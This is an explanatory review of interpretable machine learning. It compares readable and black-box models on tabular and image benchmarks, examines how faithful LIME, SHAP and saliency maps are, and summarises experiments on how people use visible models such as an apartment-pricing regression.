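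### Benchmarks on tables

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, the researchers concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This rules out the idea that only a black box can be accurate, but black boxes could still be more accurate on average.

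TabArena, a public benchmark, gives an idea of its size. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, rejecting duplicates, tiny datasets, data with quality problems and tasks that nobody would really need to predict. One of the models they tested is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, an additive model of the same type as the pneumonia model. For each dataset, they measured how far a model fell short of the best one with

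(model's error − best error) / model's error

and then averaged over the datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. A model with an AUC of 0.90 has a shortfall of 20% if the best model reaches 0.92.

In 2025, the EBM's average shortfall was 14.4%, compared with 8.3% for LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. By late 2026, when Cheng, Gao and colleagues published the scores of 99 entries in *TabAbax* (2026), these figures had risen to 20.6% and 17.1%, mainly because the best models had improved. Most of the new leaders are pretrained tabular models, which developers usually train on huge numbers of artificial tables. Such a model takes the labelled rows of a new dataset as part of its input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

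The last column of the table below shows the 2026 averages converted to AUCs for an imaginary dataset on which the EBM scores 0.900. The conversion is rough because it applies averages over many datasets and several error measures to a single case.

| Model | Can people follow it? | Average shortfall | AUC on the imaginary dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | No | 7.6% | 0.914 |
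| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 17.1% | 0.904 |
| EBM (additive) | Mostly | 20.6% | 0.900 |
| Random forest | No | 22.7% | 0.897 |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes, with few inputs | 33.8% | 0.880 |

Boosted trees predict only slightly better than the EBM. If a lender drew 1,000 pairs at random, each with one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, LightGBM would rank about 4 more pairs correctly than the EBM, and TabPFN-3.5 about 14 more. Both models beat the EBM fairly consistently, though. TabArena's 2026 Elo ratings, which use the same system as chess ratings, imply that the EBM would beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets and TabPFN-3.5 on about 3%.

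The EBM in the table blends the predictions of several EBMs with different settings, which makes it more accurate but harder to read than a single EBM. Without the blending, its shortfall was 21.2%. TabArena leaves out points scores and single small trees, so it can't show how much accuracy the shortest models lose.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods, including small trees, on 216 datasets, but it doesn't test any black boxes. For predicting a quantity, such as a price, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly beat linear models and small trees. For yes-or-no predictions, the EBM was slightly ahead, and logistic regression and small trees performed almost equally well.

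The near tie is hard to reconcile with TabArena, where linear models came far behind the EBM. TabArena's figure combines the two kinds of task, which explains some of the difference. The choice of datasets may explain more, since Erickson and colleagues excluded most of the datasets in older benchmarks. A developer who wants to use logistic regression has good reason to also try an additive model on the same data.

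Pretrained models do not always predict best, either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), boosted trees and a pretrained model called TabICL scored within about 0.02 of each other on eight clinical datasets. The boosted trees scored higher on two sets of intensive-care records.

Some researchers are trying to make the new models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of a pretrained model with a weighted average of the outcomes in the training rows. A loan officer could see that a prediction rested mostly on, say, twelve past borrowers. On 55 datasets, this version was 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of TabICL. But the network that measures how similar borrowers are is as opaque as before. Prototype networks for images have the same weakness.

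Rudin objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. In real projects, she argues, people look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data, fix them and train again, and they can do this better with a model they can read. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reworking the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models were ultimately sparse.

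A readable model can help a team find problems in its data, as the pneumonia researchers found when their rules exposed the asthma problem. That is a good reason to train a readable model but a weaker reason to deploy one, because the team can also train a boosted model on the repaired data, and that model may again predict slightly better, as in the benchmarks.

### Images and raw signals

Most photographs of an albatross leave no doubt about what the bird is. The correct label depends much less on chance than a loan default does, so noise gives little reason to expect a simple model to do as well as a complex one. Images also lack meaningful columns of data for a model to start from. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and the readable image models that compete with it all contain a large neural network. The relevant comparison is therefore between an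 ordinary network and one with a readable part.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that many such designs become much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest vision benchmarks. It cites the concept bottleneck and prototype papers, but those papers report mixed results. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of photographs. The concept model misclassified 19.9% when they trained its two parts together and about 24% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues found that adding prototypes reduced accuracy on birds by up to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the network they started from.

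Joint training comes closer to the ordinary network's accuracy in the bird figures, but it also leaves more room for leakage. Some of the accuracy it recovers may therefore come from information that the concept names don't describe. A developer who wants the names to describe accurately what the model uses may have to accept the larger loss of accuracy.

A black box's lead on a test set can also be partly misleading. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word refers to the type of machine and gives no direct information about the patient's lungs. The accuracy a network gains from such a clue at one hospital can disappear at another. A model that had to base its predictions on named signs of disease would have less opportunity to use the word, although leakage could still let some of that information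 through.

Sound recordings and heart traces pose the same problem as photographs, because a single voltage reading, like a single pixel, means little by itself. Developers can compute familiar measurements such as heart rate first, then give them to an additive model. This works well if the measurements capture what matters, but the model can't use any pattern that nobody thought to measure. Zapata Gonzalez, who favours interpretable models for data in tables, accepts that images and language are different.

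### Costs that accuracy scores leave out

Concept models need labels that ordinary networks don't. If radiologists marked 20 signs of disease on each of 10,000 X-rays, at ten seconds per sign, the work would take about 560 hours. They might have to repeat some of it if the list of signs turned out to be incomplete.

Readable models for tables need less labelling but more thought, because someone has to decide what "readable" means for the people concerned and turn raw records into meaningful inputs. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points, before he finished it with the help of the RiskSLIM program. She argues that in high-stakes work this effort is worth making to avoid a flawed model, but admits that many organisations have no analysts with the right training.

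Computing time is a smaller drawback. In TabArena, the full search for good EBM settings took about 1,330 seconds per 1,000 rows of data, compared with 420 for LightGBM. Once trained, the EBM was faster, taking 0.2 seconds to predict 1,000 cases compared with LightGBM's 2.6. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary trees. The optimal trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate, although other studies have found them a point or two more accurate than ordinary trees.

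Complicated models that need many inputs are also more vulnerable to data-entry errors. Rudin notes that people type the answers for COMPAS into a survey by hand. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one error. For the rule list, which has three inputs, the figure is 3%. Benchmarks use the data as recorded, so a model that depends on many hand-typed answers may do worse in a courthouse than it did in testing.

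### How large the trade-off is

On recidivism, credit default and the pneumonia data, where outcomes are noisy and people can readily interpret the inputs, readable models have matched the accuracy of the black boxes that researchers tried. Across a broader range of tabular datasets, a good additive model is slightly less accurate than boosted trees and trails the newest pretrained models by somewhat more. A linear model loses much more accuracy when the relationships in the data are nonlinear. On images, adding a readable part to a network has reduced accuracy by between zero and about 6 points, and a model that people can follow all the way from the pixels is rarely competitive.

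These averages don't show how much accuracy a particular lender or hospital would lose by using an interpretable model. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The reported accuracy would depend on how hard the organisation tried, since a carelessly built points score can make a black box look good by comparison. Rudin responds that a company reporting a poor effort would risk public criticism from anyone able to build a better interpretable model.

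## How are finished models explained, and do the explanations match the model?

A lender that keeps its neural network still has to tell applicants why it refused them. It can use a post-hoc explanation program, which runs the finished network on altered applications or measures how the output responds to each input. Several such programs are free and work with almost any model. Researchers have tested in several ways whether the explanations match what the network computes.

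### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple model that only has to be accurate near one case. Suppose the network gives an applicant a 31% chance of default. LIME makes many randomly changed copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A slope of 0.8 for debt means that an extra $1,000 of debt adds about 0.8 percentage points to the predicted risk for similar applicants. The slope depends on how far the copies spread from the original, which someone has to choose, and it can vary between runs because the changes are random.

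SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing winnings among players in a game. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its output for a baseline, usually the average case.

Suppose a network predicts a 10% risk of default for a borrower with low debts and a long credit history. High debts alone raise the prediction to 30%, a short history alone raises it to 20%, and both together raise it to 60%. For an applicant with both, SHAP divides the extra 50 points between them. If we add the high debts first, they contribute 30 − 10 = 20 points. If we add them after the short history, they contribute 60 − 20 = 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so the debts receive 30 points. The short history contributes 10 or 30 points, depending on the order, and receives 20.

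By themselves, the two problems add only 20 and 10 points. The other 20 points come from their interaction, and SHAP has given half of these to each input. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the general rule, which is that Shapley values divide every interaction equally among the inputs involved. The applicant sees only the 30 and the 20, which look just the same when there is no interaction at all:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A receives | B receives |
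|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with an interaction | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Network without one | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

If the applicant pays off the debts, the predicted risk falls to 20% with the first network and 30% with the second. The lender's limit is 25%, so the applicant would get the loan under the first network and be refused again under the second, even though the two explanations were identical.

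Developers can report interactions between inputs separately. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), programs can compute SHAP interaction values exactly for models built from many decision trees. But these values don't show whether a negative interaction means two inputs substitute for each other or one switches the other off. They also make the explanation longer, since 20 inputs form 190 pairs.

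SHAP also needs a definition of an absent input. A common choice is to replace the missing value with values from other borrowers. This can pair an age of 20 with thirty years of credit history, and the network's output for that combination means little. The alternative is to draw only on borrowers who resemble the applicant in the remaining inputs. But then an input that the network ignores can receive a large share because it is correlated with one that the network uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent, which they rarely are in a loan file.

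### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

Most explanations of image models are saliency maps, which highlight the areas of a picture that matter most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "albatross" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the picture with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient back through the network, setting negative values to zero as it goes.

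All of these show where the network is sensitive, but not what it does with the information there. In Rudin's example, the map explaining why a photograph of a dog might be a "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map explaining why it might be a "transverse flute". She adds that papers usually print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the similarity.

A lender can confirm a counterfactual explanation, such as that an applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, by rerunning the network with that change. But there are usually many counterfactuals. The same applicant might also have qualified with one more year of credit history, and the lender has to decide which to mention.

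### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation were completely faithful to the black box, it could replace it. Any other post-hoc explanation is sometimes wrong, and the reader can't tell when. For example, an explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in.

Even a second model that closely matches the original's outputs may explain it wrongly, because it can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

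The argument works well against the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a separate model meant to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. It works less well against a partial explanation such as a counterfactual, which can describe exactly how one change would affect the decision for one applicant, even though it couldn't replace the network.

Some researchers go further and prove that a partial explanation is correct. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantee the same prediction when the other inputs change by up to a stated amount. A program finds such a set by starting with all the inputs and removing them one at a time, checking after each removal that the guarantee still holds. A lender could then tell an applicant that their debt and late payments were enough for the refusal, and that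 changing the other inputs within the stated limit would not have reversed it.

These proofs take a lot of computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding the smallest sufficient set is even harder for neural networks in general, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). Additive models without interaction terms, which are the easiest to read, are also the easiest to explain with a guarantee, because the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

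So the dilemma does not rule out accurate answers to narrow questions, but somebody has to think of the questions. A hospital could have discovered the asthma fault in its pneumonia network by changing "asthma" from no to yes and watching the predicted risk fall, but it would have needed a reason to try asthma. Caruana and colleagues' additive model showed the curve for asthma along with all the others.

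*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) raises a related objection about contesting decisions. Someone who disputes the output of LIME or SHAP is disputing another system's approximation, which leaves the original model unchallenged. This is a fair criticism of a LIME slope, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed on the network itself.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

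In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map changes when the network it explains changes. They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until nothing it had learned remained. After each step they redrew the map and compared it with the original. In another test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network has learned nothing about what a 3 looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

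Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, areas that had counted in favour of a label often switched to counting against it, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without having learned anything.

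Researchers still use the test. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomising only the final layer reduced the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39, where 1 means the same ordering of pixels and 0 means no relation. For SmoothGrad maps, the correlation was still 0.75. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map.

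Similarity scores need careful interpretation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that maps can stay similar because even a random network preserves some of the image's structure. The paper itself found that LIME and a sampling version of SHAP scored about 0.86 for similarity of shape on two networks with random parameters, although the pixel rankings had changed considerably. Both methods first divide the image into patches, whose outlines stay the same whatever the network does.

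Passing this test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network, not that they are right. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tried a harder test, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it was useless as a clue. The third version had no watermarks. If saliency maps show what a network has learned, a watermark should stand out far more in the maps for networks that had learned to use it.

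The watermark stood out in the maps for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3%. The five methods included integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks, but not LIME or Grad-CAM.

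The result casts doubt on one of the field's best-known successes. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a saliency method to show that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues ran two variants of that method, one with the same settings as the 2019 study, and the method highlighted watermarks whether or not the network relied on them. The network in the 2019 study may well have used the watermark, but the saliency map alone was weak evidence that it did.

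### When explainers disagree

Users who don't trust one explanation method often try several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

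Krishna and colleagues measured how much six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, disagreed on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs. On the news articles, they compared each pair of methods on the 11 most important words, and for most pairs fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

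They also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Newer studies find much the same. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked them quite differently. Home ownership came first in LIME's list and eleventh in SHAP's. Even a small choice in preparing the data can change the explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of dividing one continuous input, age, into bands while the classifier stayed the same. Depending on the set-up, between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values but no change in the predicted class.

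Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method measures something different. LIME estimates how the output changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, so both can be right even when their results have opposite signs. Imagine a network that uses only the number of credit cards a person has. It predicts a 12% risk on average, 30% for someone with four cards and 27% for someone with five. An applicant with five cards gets a SHAP value of +15 percentage points, because 27% is 15 points above average. The local slope, which LIME estimates, is negative because the predicted risk would be higher with one card fewer and lower with one card more.

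This is a good defence of the methods, but not of how people use them. Most applicants would take +15 to mean that they have too many cards, but closing one would raise their predicted risk to 30%.

### What an attribution cannot tell you

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of mistake is not confined to odd examples. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

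φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f

An attribution method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose someone wants to use the attribution to decide whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. They need a rule, such as "yes, if the number is positive". Its sensitivity is the rate at which it is guaranteed to answer yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the rate at which it is guaranteed to answer no when no is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any such rule

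specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to catch 80% of the true cases, it can't be guaranteed to reject more than 20% of the false ones. A person could match those rates without looking at the explanation, by answering yes at random 80% of the time.

The proof relies on the baseline, because a SHAP value depends partly on what the network does for borrowers very different from the applicant. A network can behave in any given way for borrowers similar to the applicant and still produce any given attribution, because its behaviour for other borrowers can make up the difference. This requires a type of model flexible enough to behave in unrelated ways for different borrowers, as most neural networks are. Linear models are not that flexible, and their attributions are correct.

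To test whether a worst-case theorem matters for networks produced by ordinary training, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to answer two questions, whether to raise or lower an input to get a higher output and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better, probably because both questions are about small changes. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

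Some researchers recommend testing the network directly. To find out whether it is sensitive to a watermark, they would change the watermark's pixels and see whether the output changes. For ten pixels and a network whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the pixels changes the output by more than 1%, without any false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that have to change together, so the test is practical only when someone has already narrowed down the question.

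### Problems that readable models share

Some of the recent criticism also applies to readable models. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model has to adjust for age to see whether a patient's reading is unusual. Age therefore gets a weight in the model even though age alone doesn't help predict the disease. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to variables like this.

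An attribution that gives weight to age is correct if the question is what changes the model's output. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the disease becomes more common with age, and a scientist would be wrong to take it as a lead. Haufe and colleagues point out that the weights of a plain linear model would mislead both of them in the same way. To avoid the mistake, people need to know how the inputs are related in the world, which no description of the model contains.

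Rankings of inputs have a similar weakness. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once match each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every input in order. In a credit model, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and another a model that relies mainly on the ratio, even if the runs differ only in a random starting number. The researchers found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

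Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values, reporting a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. The average is useful for learning about borrowers in general, but less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of the networks made that decision.

### The case for leaving post-hoc methods

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2024), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, conclude that researchers should stop trying to repair post-hoc methods. They argue that explanations for people who act on predictions, such as teachers and doctors, should arrive within seconds, be accurate or at least come with a level of confidence, suggest an action, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent between similar cases. They say post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes, rarely come with a measure of confidence,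 and can change with the random seed. Testing these methods on experts doesn't help much, because experts tend to prefer explanations that fit their existing beliefs.

Swamy and colleagues propose neural networks with readable parts. Unlike Rudin, they don't want to go back to traditional models, which they expect to lose out to neural networks. In InterpretCC, people first sort the inputs into meaningful groups. For each case, one part of the network picks the few groups needed, and smaller networks make the prediction from those groups alone. A teacher could see that a prediction about a student used only attendance and quiz results, and could be certain of it because the smaller networks had no access to anything else.

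That is a stronger guarantee than SHAP offers, but it covers only which information went in. The teacher still can't see what the smaller networks did with that information, or why the network picked those groups. Swamy and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of a language model during training to see which skills it has gained. They accept that this is slow and depends on a good choice of tests.

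Explanations also call for caution when the explainer and the model belong to the same company. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can deliberately make some explainers, including LIME and SHAP, produce misleading explanations.

### Where post-hoc methods help, and how to measure their error

People who use these methods mostly find them worthwhile. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44% said that explanations had helped significantly in a recent project and 32% said they had helped moderately. Their most common aims were to find patterns in data, increase trust and debug models. But people who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond. Also, 24% had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or assumed that they were.

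Post-hoc methods are best suited to debugging, because a developer can test the explanation. If a saliency map highlights a watermark, the developer can remove the watermark and see what happens. This test would have worked in Clark and colleagues' experiment, where the maps failed. On pictures without watermarks, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 for networks that had learned to rely on them, but hardly changed for networks trained on pictures with uninformative watermarks. Explanations save developers time because nobody can test every region of every picture, and a wrong one leads only to an unnecessary test. An applicant who acts on a wrong explanation can lose much more and usually can't run the network to check it.

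Scientists can work in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a team that used Shapley values to study which rules for admitting patients to cancer trials affect the trials' results. The team took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow in general, but Shapley values are a sensible way to choose which rules to study first, and researchers can then repeat the analysis without one of those rules. Rerunning a model shows what the model depends on, but because of the problem with blood pressure and age, a claim about the disease needs new data or an experiment.

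Developers can also measure how closely an explanation matches the model. For LIME, they can make new altered copies of an application and check how well the linear model predicts the network's outputs on them. For an image, they can run a deletion test, which removes the most strongly highlighted areas first and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the highlighting is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when areas are removed in random order.

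Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a network that classifies breast scans and found that the result depends on how areas are removed. When they painted areas black, average confidence during deletion was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order, so the Grad-CAM maps seemed hardly better than chance. When they made the network skip the areas, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512. A scan with black squares is unlike anything seen in training, so the network's confidence drops sharply whichever areas are blacked out first. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate networks.

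## Do people understand and decide better when they can see how a model works?

A loan officer who uses a points-based scoring model can read the model itself, so she doesn't need a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. She may still misread the model, or read it correctly without benefiting from it. Experiments that show people how a model works measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they catch its errors, and whether they make better decisions with it. People can predict the output well but still miss errors and make poor decisions.

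### Pricing apartments with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough experiments. Across four studies, 3,800 online workers in the United States priced apartments with a model's help. The researchers preregistered each one, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The model was a linear regression. In its clear form, people could see the weights, and in its black-box form they saw only which facts went in and what price came out. The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight. The two-fact version was

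price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet came to $1,015,000. The eight-fact version added details such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same model price, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model looked.

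In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. A fifth group had no model. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary test apartments, which came from a set with an average price of about $1.2 million.

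| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between their price and the model's | Error in their own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear model, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear model, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

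People predicted the clear two-fact model's output much better than any other version's. The group shown all eight weights made the worst guesses of the four groups.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. Anyone who accepted its price every time would have been wrong by about $180,000 on average, so following it closely was a good strategy. People with the clear two-fact model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, and their own price estimates were about equally accurate. People's errors were roughly $95,000 smaller with a model than without one, whether or not they could see inside it.

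The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large error. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom is reasonable for most apartments but far too high for a tiny one with several bathrooms. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. It had no real selling price, so they measured how far people's estimates were from the model's.

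People with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the clear model showed how much weight it gave to bathrooms. The effect was statistically reliable but small, and the model's clarity explained just under 1% of the variation in how far people's estimates were from the inflated price.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model priced it at $1.19 million. People with a model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one, and those with a clear model made larger errors than those with a black box. However, the groups did not differ significantly on the preregistered measure, which was how far people's estimates were from the model's price.

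New York prices are unusually high, so people unfamiliar with them might have relied on the model. The second experiment therefore divided all the prices by ten and repeated the procedure with 750 new people. The results were much the same, including the weaker correction of the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment.

### Why people missed errors they could have seen

The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand people first priced all twelve apartments on their own. Only then did they see the model and revise their prices. To measure how far they moved, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weight of advice:

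|final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway to the model's price, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 with the clear two-fact model and 0.60 with the eight-fact black box, a difference that could easily be chance. This time, people with a clear model were as good as everyone else at correcting the model's prices for unusual apartments.

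The researchers suspected two possible reasons why the effect had vanished. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's price when they chose a final price. Those who could predict the clear model well had guessed high, and may have stayed close to that number. Alternatively, the display of weights may have drawn attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment before any weights appeared, so they had a chance to notice the three bathrooms.

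The fourth experiment separated these explanations. It dropped the step in which people guessed what price the model would predict, so they had no earlier guess to stick to. All 800 participants used the two-fact model, and half of them saw a warning on the unusual apartments that these might be outliers.

Without the warning, people with the clear model priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the black box priced it at $1.32 million. The $110,000 gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation. Nobody had made an earlier guess, so sticking to one could not have caused the gap. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

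A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million. People who weren't warned estimated its price at $1.03 million with the clear model and $0.92 million with the black box. Those who were warned estimated $0.89 million with the clear model and $0.84 million with the black box, a smaller gap that was not statistically significant.

Distraction is therefore the better explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not track what people looked at or ask them to explain their prices. A warning also hints that the model may be wrong, so it does more than redirect attention. The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases automatically, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them, but they did not test this combination.

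Some people can find errors by reading a model. The researchers saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the invented apartments. They were looking for faults, much as Caruana and colleagues were when they found the asthma curve, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A lender could therefore have analysts look for bad weights before release, without expecting loan officers to find them during a working day.

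However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which even data scientists put too much trust in both SHAP and a program for building additive models, and misused them.

The apartment experiments were also short and used one simple kind of model with people who had no professional stake in the answer. An officer who works with the same score for a year might stop finding the weights distracting or stop looking at them.

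### Which visible models are easiest to follow?

The eight-fact results suggest that a visible model can be too complicated to help. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. The team wrote sets of rules by hand so that they could change one feature at a time. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody had prior knowledge of the subject.

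For each question, people worked out what the rules recommended, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The team recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long breaks.

New concepts added the most time. A lender's rules might define "stretched borrower" as someone with high debts or two recent late payments, and then use that term in later lines. Each extra definition added about 6 seconds, compared with about 1 second for an extra line and about 2 for an extra item in a rule's conclusion. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no reliable effect.

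People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time instead of giving it a name. Programmers and lawyers usually do the opposite because they assume named definitions make a text easier to read. Lage and colleagues suspect that the definitions made it harder to scan for the relevant line.

None of these features had a significant effect on accuracy. People took longer over complicated rules but mostly still got the answer, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed and the practice test had removed those who struggled. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changing a fact than to work out a recommendation, and they got more of those questions wrong.

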